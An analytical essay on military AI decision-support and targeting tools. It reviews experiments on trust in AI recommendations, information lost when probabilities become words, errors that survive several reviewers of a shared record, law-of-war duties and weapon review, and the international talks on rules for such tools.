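Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, and two colleagues used a more realistic task than an aircraft quiz, which involves no victims. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, they built a close replica of an AI targeting tool and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes the basic comparison, in which participants assess target intelligence from either AI or human analysts.

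*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially when many civilians were at risk. More detailed information eliminated the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, and Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for assuming it without testing. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations led participants to evaluate the software's recommendations more thoughtfully.

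This is probably the best available evidence against the idea that soldiers simply obey a targeting program. But an approval gap measures trust in software relative to trust in people, and both can be too high. For example, if reviewers approved 70 percent of wrong recommendations from software and 80 percent of wrong ones from analysts, they would be averse to the algorithm but still approve most of its mistakes.

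Extra detail helps if it lets a reviewer tell a good recommendation from a bad one, but a recommendation of the wrong target can also be very detailed. Kahn and colleagues note that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

These results can be reconciled with the testimony about Lavender, because a participant in an experiment has no queue of names, no superior demanding more targets and no order to accept a list. Someone who would hesitate in the experiment might not do so in a unit where approval is the procedure. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that an army can tell its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the excessive trust comes from the order rather than the reviewer's psychology.

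Shereshevsky worries more about volume. He compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with software that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Even if officers approved every target from the human process and algorithm aversion led them to approve only a tenth of the software's, they would still approve 18 times as many attacks with the software.

### Trust in tools that do not kill

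In October 2023, Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in imaginary AI systems, varying the systems' features to estimate how much each one mattered (*AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko 2026). The officers trusted AI more when it was precise, had some human control and international oversight, and served non-lethal purposes. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024), an earlier summary, reported that service members were generally doubtful about teaming up with machines in a war against a major power.

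The officers' preference for non-lethal uses somewhat supports Grand-Clément's worry about tasks that look low-risk, since officers may check a maintenance forecast less carefully than a strike recommendation. But this is an inference from what officers said about trust, and Lushenko did not observe them using any software.

There is less evidence on intelligence staff. In an experiment for the National Intelligence University (2023), which educates American intelligence officers, experienced professionals worked more accurately with AI that gave more explainable recommendations, but they engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. People who considered themselves non-experts were more likely to accept recommendations that the software presented differently each time. The recommendations concerned display settings, so the experiment provides little evidence of how an analyst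 would treat a claim about a building. But it does show that changing how a recommendation is presented can affect whether people accept it.

### When a probability becomes a word

Intelligence often reaches a commander without the figures behind it. British analysts describe likelihood using a standard set of terms, the Probability Yardstick, and separately rate their confidence in the analysis. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Alan Turing Institute commissioned by British intelligence bodies, examined how machine learning results should fit into this system.

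They describe an analyst who starts with several technical measures, such as error rates at different thresholds and the origin of the training data. The analyst reduces these to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, then combines those two into one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating helps determine the word that the minister or official reads.

Each step makes the result easier to use and discards something. Consider two invented programs that examine 1,000 buildings, of which 100 are military.

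| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Military buildings flagged | 80 | 60 |
| Civilian buildings flagged | 20 | 0 |
| Military buildings missed | 20 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 0% |

Both programs make 40 mistakes, so they are equally accurate. But a fifth of the buildings that Program A flags are civilian, while Program B flags no civilian buildings. An officer deciding whether to attack a flagged building needs the figure in the last row of the table, which the first simplification removed.

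Expressing a probability as a word loses more information. Suppose "likely" covers everything from 55 to 75 percent. Of ten buildings that are each "likely" to be ammunition stores, between two and five will probably be something else. Combining judgements makes this worse. If a building is likely to be an ammunition store and likely to be empty of civilians, and the two are unrelated, the chance that both are true is between 30 and 56 percent. A reader who sees "likely" twice may not realise that the chance of both could be below 50 percent.

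A map symbol usually contains even less information. If a program puts a red square on any building it rates above 50 percent, a building at 51 percent looks the same as one at 99. Shading the square by probability would help only if everyone read the shades the same way and the next program kept them.

Hughes and colleagues also ran an exercise in which 16 senior British officials responded to fictional AI results about a threat to election security. The officials examined these results much more closely than they would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could explain, and they wanted confirmation from other sources. They were more willing to believe that AI had detected an event than that it had found the cause. They saw its results as a reason to investigate, but not as enough to justify drastic action.

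Participants with technical knowledge led the discussion, and one official said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend giving everyone a plain assessment, with technical details available on request, and holding short expert briefings before important meetings. These measures are sensible for a cabinet office but hard to apply to an officer handling hundreds of files.

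The exercise was small, and Hughes and colleagues excluded tactical decisions. They also did not compare percentages, words and symbols as ways of showing uncertainty, so the exercise shows what officials wanted to know but not which format leads to better decisions. Researchers could easily make that comparison by giving officers the same files with the uncertainty shown as a number, a word or a coloured square, then counting how many asked for more evidence.

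The officials were cautious partly because they knew the information came from AI. Hughes and colleagues think final reports need not mention every minor use of AI, since too much detail could overload readers. That is reasonable for a report, but if a database doesn't show that AI was involved, its users lose that reason for caution. If a program writes "ammunition store" in the same field where a human analyst would have written it, later reviewers will probably treat it as an ordinary fact.

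### Three reviewers and one record

Armed forces often respond to the risk of error by adding reviewers. How much this helps depends on what the reviewers look at. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 records, 20 are wrong, and a reviewer who examines a wrong record catches the error 60 percent of the time. Both figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real military.

If one reviewer misses 40 percent of 20 errors, 8 remain. If three reviewers work independently, an error survives only if all three miss it. The chance of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent, which leaves about 1.3 errors. But if all three consult the same faulty record, only the first check adds information. Three people have then signed the file, but 8 errors remain, as many as with one reviewer.

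The next table varies the assumptions.

| How the three reviewers work | Wrong records left, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Independently, each catching 60% | 1.3 |
| Independently, each catching 90% of ten easy errors and 30% of ten hard ones | 3.4 |
| Independently but in a hurry, each catching 30% | 6.9 |
| From the same record, so that only the first check adds information | 8 |
| By comparing the file only with the faulty record itself | 20 |

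In the second row, each reviewer still catches 60 percent of errors on average, but nearly three times as many errors get past all the reviewers because they all struggle with the same hard cases. Separate sources are therefore not enough to make checks fully independent. A plausible reason is that reviewers are likely to miss an error that matches what they already assume, as Anna Greipl argues in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). For example, software trained only on how able-bodied people move might mark someone with an unusual gait as a threat, and several officers with the same assumptions might all agree.

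Rushing reviewers can do almost as much damage as having them rely on the same source. If haste halves the share of errors each reviewer catches, three reviewers still miss 6.9 errors, which is hardly better than one reviewer with enough time. An army with few staff might do better to have one person check a file against a new photograph than to have three people approve it quickly.

The last row resembles what probably happened at Minab, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would not change the result.

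### How far one person represents a staff

Most of these experiments test one person who sees one recommendation and gives one answer. They provide fair evidence about the last reviewer in a chain, if that reviewer can see the recommendation and check it, but much weaker evidence about the chain as a whole.

In the easier aircraft rounds, participants who doubted the advice could find the right answer by looking again at the wings on the screen. An officer who doubts the label "naval facility" may have to find the original image, ask another office for a newer one and wait. Because checking takes more time and effort in a headquarters, people probably do less of it there than in the experiment.

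Participants also formed their own opinions before they saw the advice, which was presented to them as advice. Staff often see the software's label first and may never form a separate opinion. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes between a commander who sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the software's choice, and one whose options the system has already narrowed. Experiments that ask people to accept or reject a single recommendation can reveal the first problem but not the second.

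Kahn and colleagues also could not test whether participants would miss something because the software had failed to warn them, which is the kind of mistake reported at Central Command. When no advice arrived, participants moved on.

An adviser that is wrong half the time is a poor model of software that has been right for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' caution might therefore fade after a few hundred correct recommendations.

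Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice. Those rounds combined less time with a hidden feature, so it is unclear which one mattered. The time pressure of having seven seconds to look at a picture also differs from that of a twelve-hour shift with a growing queue.

Real staffs have some advantages over the volunteers in these experiments. Colleagues can question one another, a lawyer may notice what an analyst missed, and people who know that a mistake could kill a family may try harder than volunteers earning course credit. The experiments may therefore overstate the errors of a careful staff with time to talk. They may also understate the errors of a hurried staff that shares a database. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Bode (2025) also warns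 against concentrating on the final human check.

### An experiment that would measure a cascade

Kahn and colleagues suggest team experiments to test the effect of military procedures. Such experiments could also measure a cascade directly. In each team, an analyst would examine the software's label for a building, a planner would choose a weapon from the available stock, a lawyer would review the file, and a commander would approve or reject the attack.

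The researchers would prepare two versions of every file, one correct and one with a planted error. The error might be a school labelled as a barracks, a family the software failed to flag, or an inventory figure that wrongly rules out the smallest bomb. Different teams would receive different versions. If 70 percent of teams approved the attack when the file contained the error and 10 percent when it didn't, the error would have caused the 60-percentage-point difference. The accounts from Somalia, Gaza and Minab can't show an error's effect this way, because nobody can rerun a strike with a corrected database.

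In half of the teams, all the reviewers would share one record, and in the other half each reviewer would have a separate source. Sixty teams of four would need 240 people. If each team handled 40 files, four of them with planted errors, there would be 120 errors under each arrangement. On the earlier assumptions, reviewers would miss about 8 errors with separate sources and 48 with a shared record, a difference large enough for the experiment to detect. If the real numbers were 24 and 36, the gap could easily be due to chance, and the researchers would need several times as many teams.

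Besides final approvals, the software should record whether each person opened the original evidence, how long they spent on it and whether they passed any doubts on to others. Some files should contain correct warnings from the software, so that the researchers can count how often people ignore good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice. Other groups could do the same work with less time, with a person's name on the advice instead of the program's, or with a percentage instead of a symbol.

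Questioning participants afterwards would help explain the results. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), published by the Australian Army Research Centre, reports an experiment on AI and battlefield decisions that was more tightly controlled than the pilot study before it. Participants answered an open-ended questionnaire immediately after making their choices. In a cascade experiment, this could distinguish a lawyer who trusted the software from one who assumed the analyst had already checked it. Both would leave the same record of clicks, but the first needs a better understanding of the program and the second a clearer division of responsibility.

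Participants may behave more carefully when they know researchers are watching, as Hughes and colleagues warned about their own exercise. An army could reduce this problem by planting the errors in a routine exercise, where staff already work against practice targets and have other tasks to do.

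## Legal duties and proposed rules for tools that are not weapons

The law of war has no separate rules for software that informs an attack. Its duties bind states and people, and apply equally whether a wrong target label came from a program or a paper map. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, contains the main duties. The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified the protocol, but its core duties also bind them as customary law, meaning practices that states follow because they consider them legally binding.

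### What every attacker must do

Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at military objectives, combatants and civilians who are taking part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions, including to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. Many governments interpret "feasible" as whatever is practicable at the time, given both military and humanitarian considerations.

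A commander can fulfil these duties only with information and weapons that other people have provided, although the duties contain no reference to databases or supply.

| Duty | Question for the commander | Upstream product that affects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is this a military objective? | The label in the target database |
| Verification | Have we done everything feasible to check? | The date and source of the evidence |
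| Proportionality | Would the civilian harm be excessive? | The estimate of how many people are there |
| Choice of weapon | Which available weapon would harm civilians least? | Stocks and aircraft schedules |
| Choice of target | Would a safer target give a similar advantage? | The scores in the planning program |

Lawyers usually illustrate the duty in the last row with a railway line, which an air force can often cut in open country instead of at a station in a town. Planning software raises the same issue. In the earlier example of three targets and three sorties, attacking A and B scored 16 points, and attacking A and C scored 15. Since such scores are rough, the two plans arguably offer a similar advantage. If families live beside B and nobody lives near C, the commander should attack A and C. But a commander who sees only the program's top plan won't know about the alternative.

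Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, which include troop movements and other preparations for combat as well as attacks. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate from states to promote the law of war, applies this duty to software. Its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* argues that armed forces should consider designing decision-support tools to protect civilians, for example by tracking where they are or recognising protective emblems. On this reading, an officer who decides where to store small guided bombs may already have some duty to think about the people living near likely targets. A breach would be hard to prove, because the protocol doesn't specify how much care is enough.

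### What a commander may take on trust

No commander can re-examine every photograph, so courts ask what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. The classic case is Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed Soviet troops were close behind him. An American military tribunal acquitted him of that charge in 1948 because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him.

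Later courts have expected more than an honest belief. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person, "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her", would have expected excessive civilian casualties. Britain adopted a similar standard when it ratified the protocol in 1998, declaring that commanders must base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them from all sources.

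It is unclear whose information counts as available. Before the Minab strike, an analyst's note about the school was in an American military system that nobody had connected to the main target database. The officer who approved the attack probably couldn't have found the note, but the armed force as a whole had held it for years and could have connected the two systems.

The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade raised the same problem. In 2000 a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to pursue senior leaders because officials of another agency had given them wrong information. But it also said that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets. These conclusions suggest that commanders may rely on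 upstream work if they have good reason to believe the system producing it is sound. Who checks the database is therefore a legal question as well as an administrative one.

How far a commander may rely on unchecked information also depends on the time available and on any signs that the information is unreliable. If a force has 1,000 planned targets and rechecking each takes half an hour, the work takes 500 hours, or about one eight-hour day for 63 people. That is probably feasible for a headquarters that spends weeks preparing for a war, but half an hour may be impossible for a platoon under fire. Once a program has warned that the evidence is old, as reportedly happened before Minab, it is much harder to argue that relying on that evidence was reasonable.

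A wrong record can also keep a rule meant for cases of doubt from being applied. Under the protocol, an attacker who is unsure whether a school has a military use must presume that it does not. Since 2023 the Pentagon's law of war manual has required commanders to presume that any person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. The entry "naval facility" indicated a military objective, so an officer who trusted it would have had no doubt.

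Blanchard and Bruun ask whether relying on software that gives probabilities erodes duties that depend on the facts of each attack. The law sets no percentage at which a person becomes a lawful target. If a program is right about 90 percent of the people it flags, and officers attack ten of them without further checks, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one was wrongly flagged. An officer who has time to check each person but relies on the program's average accuracy has not done everything feasible to verify the targets.

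### Does weapon review reach a database?

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Lawyers and engineers do this before anyone uses the weapon in combat, so they can find faults that a commander approving an attack would not have time to find. The protocol doesn't define "means" or "method", and the disagreement about decision-support systems is largely about those two words.

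The ICRC interprets "means and methods of warfare" broadly, counting AI built into a weapon as part of the means and AI that influences how weapons are used as part of the method. Under its recommendations, states must review support tools that belong to a weapon system or to the process of using one. For all other tools involved in decisions to use force or detain people, they should consider a review at least as good practice.

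The best argument for this reading is that a program can do the same job inside a missile or outside it. Suppose a missile carries a chip that recognises ammunition stores. Everyone agrees that the missile, including the chip, needs a review. Now suppose engineers move the program to a server, and an officer copies its coordinates into an ordinary missile. A recognition error can still send the missile to the wrong building, so it would be odd if the move removed the duty to examine the program. The officer may catch the mistake, but a review could test whether officers usually do.

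The opposing reading is that a database is neither a weapon, which injures or damages something, nor a method of warfare, which is a way of fighting, such as a siege. Nearly everything an army owns influences how it uses weapons, including binoculars, weather forecasts and lorries, and nobody thinks Article 36 requires legal reviews of all these things. The review is also poorly suited to databases. A reviewer can determine whether a poisoned bullet is always illegal, but keeping a list of buildings is lawful, and the danger comes from a wrong entry that someone may add years after the review.

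Published state practice is limited and mostly favours the narrow view. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy, and a 2011 US Air Force instruction, since replaced, defined weapons as devices designed to kill, injure, disable or destroy. That definition excluded even the aircraft that launch them. The instruction extended reviews to software for disrupting an enemy's computers, but not to software that only gains access to collect data. An intelligence database would seem to fall outside the review requirement for the same reason. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that states and experts have not yet addressed the question systematically.

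The two readings give very different results for a target database and for a supply scheduler that assigns bombs and aircraft. The table also includes a possible compromise, a "reliance test" under which a tool needs a review if people attack on the basis of its output without independently establishing the same fact. This test follows from defining upstream work as work whose results the decision-maker takes as given.

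| Test | Target database | Supply scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Broad: does it influence how weapons are used? | Review | Review, including its stock and repair forecasts |
| Narrow: does it injure or damage, or form part of something that does? | No review | No review |
| Reliance: do attackers act on its output without another check? | Review | Review the part that assigns bombs to targets, but not the part that orders spare tyres |

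The broad reading, under which influence is enough, covers too much. It would require a legal review of the engine forecast that makes a third aircraft available, because the forecast can change which targets are attacked. Lawyers would then have to review most maintenance software, though they would have little to say about it. The narrow reading is too limited because it excludes the database entry that leads to a missile strike on a school. The reliance test seems better than either, but its result depends on how staff use the tool. It would require a review if a unit treats a Lavender entry as proof, but not if the unit confirms each entry from other evidence. Reviewers would therefore have to observe staff at work as well as examine the program.

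Even a quick review of the scheduler could be useful, because reviews are good at finding design faults. For example, a reviewer could change the assigned bomb from small to large and check whether the program recalculates the collateral damage estimate. If it keeps the old figure, commanders will judge proportionality using an estimate for the wrong weapon.

The database is harder to review because its content changes every day. A lawyer reviewing it in 2025 would not have looked at Minab's entry, which was one of thousands. But the lawyer could have asked how corrections reach the main record, and might have found that at least two tools for annotating images were not connected to that record. That finding would have been more useful than any opinion on whether a database is a method of warfare.

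The ICRC wants states to repeat the review whenever they use a tool in a new way or change its function or effects. This could be very demanding for modern software. Maven has had dozens of changes since Minab. If 36 of them needed a review and each review took two weeks, one team would need 72 weeks to finish, and the program would have changed again by then. States would need a faster procedure for small changes, perhaps a fixed set of test files that every new version must pass.

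### Why responsibility is hard to assign

After an unlawful attack, it is much easier to establish the state's responsibility than an individual's, because nobody needs to identify the person who made the mistake. A state is responsible for everything its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation. The Minab school's families could in principle hold the United States responsible without knowing whether the fault lay with an analyst, a programmer or a general, although they would still need a court or a government willing to hear the claim.

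To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor has to show what that person did and knew, and generally that they acted with intent or, in some courts, recklessness. Blanchard and Bruun describe what scholars call the problem of many hands, in which many people's decisions at different times produce a result. They expect support tools to spread this problem across more of the targeting cycle, because relying on software in the early phases can make it harder to explain how the decision to use force came about.

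| Party | What it controls | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the program displays and flags | Which entries are out of date |
| Data owner | The entry and how often staff refresh it | Which entries a commander will use, and when |
| Analyst | Whether to record that the building has changed | Whether the note reaches the commander |
| Commander | Whether to attack | That the note exists |

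In this table, the analyst knows about the school and the commander knows about the attack. Neither knows both, so nobody has knowingly attacked a school. Each can also point to somebody else's duty, as Palantir did after Minab.

Some of this difficulty is older than AI, as the Belgrade committee's conclusions show, but software adds to it in two ways. Nobody may be able to explain an opaque model's output, and when a program draws on dozens of sources, it can be hard to establish which one a label came from. Good records would largely solve the second problem. Audit trails, clear chains of command and procedures for investigating incidents are familiar from the debate on autonomous weapons, and Blanchard and Bruun consider them relevant to support tools too.

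But a log showing that an officer opened a file for eight seconds doesn't establish that checking the building was the officer's job. Armed forces would have to decide that beforehand. Blanchard and Bruun suggest assigning responsibility for verifying outputs at each relevant stage. Every target file could name one person who vouches for the label, another for the estimate of civilians and another for the weapon. Those people would have a strong reason to ask how old the photograph was. They would also need the authority to delay the attack until someone answered, because otherwise the rule would only give the armed forces a junior person to blame.

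Superiors can also be responsible. Under the protocol, a commander who has information that subordinates are breaking the law must take feasible measures to prevent the violations. Senior officers who receive repeated warnings about bad estimates or ignored alerts therefore have a weaker claim to ignorance than the last person to approve a strike. This may be the most promising way to hold individuals accountable for a cascade, because it applies to people who could have changed the system.

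### What governments agreed in Geneva

The international talks that have gone furthest concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's expert group adopted a report on three years of meetings, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the 128 member states had agreed on the basic elements for defining autonomous weapons and their use.

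Pressure for a treaty grew in the autumn. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that on 29 October, 163 countries in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. Five voted against, including the United States, Russia and Israel, and nine abstained.

The decision in November was weaker than most of those countries wanted. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account sympathetic to a treaty, describes how commitments were removed one after another from the drafts on the final night. By 3.30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Governments agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding.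 Because they must act by consensus, any one government can block the result.

This decision does not appear to include decision-support systems. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft from December 2025, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention. Databases and supply schedulers do not engage targets. The draft doesn't mention decision support, so its exclusion is an inference from the definition. Negotiators revised the text several times before September, but the talks remained about weapons that act without intervention. "Military AI Beyond Weapons" was discussed at a lunchtime side event during the expert group's final meeting, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

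Under the December draft, a system still counts as autonomous if a person sets the type of target in advance, but probably not if a person has to approve each attack. A manufacturer could therefore take a system outside the rules by adding an approval button, even if the operator presses it hundreds of times a day without looking at the evidence. The rules would then not cover systems whose operators passively approve everything, a practical danger that Blanchard and Bruun warn about.

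Whether the rules cover a wrong label could also depend on who or what uses it. If a database supplies the target description for an autonomous drone, the GGE on LAWS draft would have states reduce bias in the data, test the system realistically and guard against automation bias. None of those provisions applies when the database supplies the same description to a pilot, even though the description is just as likely to be wrong.

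The draft's call for "context-appropriate human judgement and control across the lifecycle" of an autonomous weapon would suit upstream tools well, because it covers design, testing and purchase as well as the attack itself. For a supply scheduler, it would require someone to take responsibility for choosing the target scores, or for counting an aircraft as available when it has a 60 percent chance of flying. Those choices can affect a strike even if they are made months before an officer sees the plan.

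Governments disagree about how much such phrases require. In a UN transcript, Türkiye says it understands references to control and human judgement as setting no new standard beyond existing law and not requiring constant human control of a weapon. If other states take the same view, extending these phrases to databases would add little to their existing duties.

### Which proposals would cover upstream tools?

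Blanchard and Bruun offer governments three options. One is to add support tools to the talks on autonomous weapons, which would make use of a decade of expertise. But governments avoid singling out any technology in those talks, so they might neglect problems specific to AI. They would also have to choose between a narrow group of tools close to weapons, which would probably exclude upstream tools, and a range so wide that discussion became superficial. After November, any new topic would also need the agreement of states that resisted even the word "negotiate".

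A separate process could fit these tools best. It could draw on experience with AI in medicine and policing, and cover surveillance and privacy. Setting one up would take time and money, and its rules might contradict those for autonomous weapons where the two kinds of system overlap. Blanchard and Bruun say its participants would have to decide whether to consider all support tools or only the high-risk ones. If they chose only the high-risk ones and measured risk by closeness to the weapon, they would leave out most of the tools in Grand-Clément's inventory.

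The remaining option is to take no specific approach and rely on general principles for military AI. These principles cover logistics and intelligence without any argument over definitions, but they are too general to guide a supply officer's decisions. Blanchard and Bruun don't choose among the three options. They recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process and that they commission research on the gaps.

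The UN General Assembly has so far produced only general principles. In Resolution 79/239, adopted on 24 December 2024, it affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, with a specific focus on areas other than autonomous weapons. The resolution is therefore the UN text that can most clearly be read to include supply and intelligence tools, but it creates no duty to test or review them. A follow-up resolution in late 2025 provided for informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. The October 2026 vote had a large majority but concerned only autonomous weapons.

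The commitments made at the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain are similarly broad. About 60 countries endorsed a Blueprint for Action in Seoul in September 2024, which calls for appropriate human involvement in developing and using military AI. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed further principles, but the United States and China did not. A separate American declaration from 2023 perhaps has the widest scope, since the State Department explained that military AI included decision support, intelligence analysis and payroll software. All these commitments are voluntary.

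The most detailed proposals are the 16 recommendations in the ICRC submission. Several address failures that earlier sections described:

- Users should be able to challenge an output and see how current the underlying data is.
- Data should include where civilians live and how they move.
- Developers should test how people use a tool, including whether they trust it too much.
- Users must not rely on a tool's output as the only basis for a legal judgement.
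- Armed forces should consider deliberately slowing some decisions to leave time for thought.
- Users should review how the tool and its operators performed, and suspend it if they find a serious problem.

The ICRC's recommended rule against relying on a single output would have forbidden the reported practice in some Israeli units of treating a Lavender entry as proof. It would be less effective against a shared error, because several sources may have copied the same old label. The ICRC recognises that a mistake in one tool can spread to later stages of planning, but its recommendation doesn't require independent sources. Adding that requirement would make the rule much more useful.

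The ICRC's submission leaves it unclear whether its recommendations cover logistics tools. It lists supply chains and equipment maintenance among the uses of decision-support systems, but directs its recommendations at decisions to use force or detain people. These clearly cover a tool that chooses a bomb for a known target, but probably not one that allocates small bombs to airbases months in advance, even though that allocation may determine what the commander can choose. The ICRC's more recent proposals for the autonomous weapons talks don't settle the question either. ICRC (2026) asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and for limits on the objects that other autonomous weapons may attack.

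| Proposal | Covers intelligence tools? | Covers logistics tools? | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add support tools to the autonomous weapons talks | Perhaps those closest to weapons | Unlikely | Undecided |
| A separate process for support tools | Yes | Only if states choose a wide scope | Undecided |
| No specific approach | In general terms | In general terms | Depends on the forum |
| ICRC recommendations | Yes, for force and detention | Mainly when they affect how weapons are used | Partly a reading of existing law |
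| General Assembly resolution 79/239 | In general terms | In general terms | No |
| Summit principles and the American declaration | In general terms | In general terms | No |
| November 2026 decision in Geneva | Apparently not | Apparently not | Undecided |
| Human judgement across the life cycle, extended to all military AI | Yes | Yes | No state is bound by such a rule |

The proposals with the widest scope contain the fewest requirements, and it is unclear how the more detailed ones apply to AI used for supply. This is partly because governments agree more easily on vague language. Rules for supply tools are also hard to write because any link between a maintenance forecast and a death usually involves many steps, and often there is no link.

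Armed forces could set requirements through their purchasing contracts without waiting for a treaty. A SIPRI briefing listed by UNODA describes procurement as the phase in which buyers specify how people will interact with a system, conduct legal reviews and test it. A contract could require a target database to display the date of its latest photograph, and a scheduler to show the second-ranked plan. It could also state whether the developer must check the data for flaws, since staff and the supplier seem to have understood that responsibility differently before Minab. These terms would bind only the buyer and the company, but an ally buying the same program would probably get the same features.

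### The case against wider rules

Wider rules could do more harm than they prevent. Most military software never contributes to an unlawful attack, and an army has a limited number of lawyers who understand targeting. If every program that touches supply needs a legal review, those lawyers will spend time on software for tyre orders and fuel invoices and have less for the database that labels buildings. Staff may also learn to treat the review as a form to complete. Civilians would be among those harmed if targeting tools were reviewed less carefully as a result.

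Delay is a more serious objection when the software protects people. Suppose a program compares planned targets with public maps and would prevent one mistaken attack a month. A six-month review before use would allow six such attacks. The ICRC accepts that support tools can help commanders comply with the law. It notes that some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and it recommends using online open sources to find out where civilians are. Rules that delayed such tools would work against its aim of protecting civilians.

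An armed force could reduce that burden without abandoning the review by letting a new program add warnings immediately, as long as nobody dropped an existing check because of it. If the program failed to flag a school, staff would be no worse off than before, though false warnings would waste some of their time. The full review would come when commanders wanted to rely on the program instead of a person. This arrangement would be hard to enforce because people start relying on a tool informally well before anybody changes the procedure, as some Central Command staff seem to have done with Maven.

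A rule limited to AI could also miss the source of the problem. It would cover Maven but might not cover the much older database that mislabelled the Minab school, unless it also applied to the data that AI tools use, as the ICRC recommends. It could also encourage a headquarters to keep an old spreadsheet with copying errors, because replacing it with an AI tool would require a legal review. This is a good reason to base duties on what a tool contributes to an attack, whatever technology it uses.

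Opponents of new rules also argue that existing law is enough. They are largely right about the person approving an attack, whom Article 57 already requires to do everything feasible. A treaty could hardly demand more. Existing law is much less clear about the duties of the people who build the record, and it lets each state decide in private what was feasible. A narrow rule could address much of this. It might require that no planned attack rely on a target label whose date and source the commander cannot see, or go ahead while a warning about the target remains unresolved. The rule would apply equally to Maven, a spreadsheet and a paper file, and would not require a review of software used for tasks such as ordering tyres.
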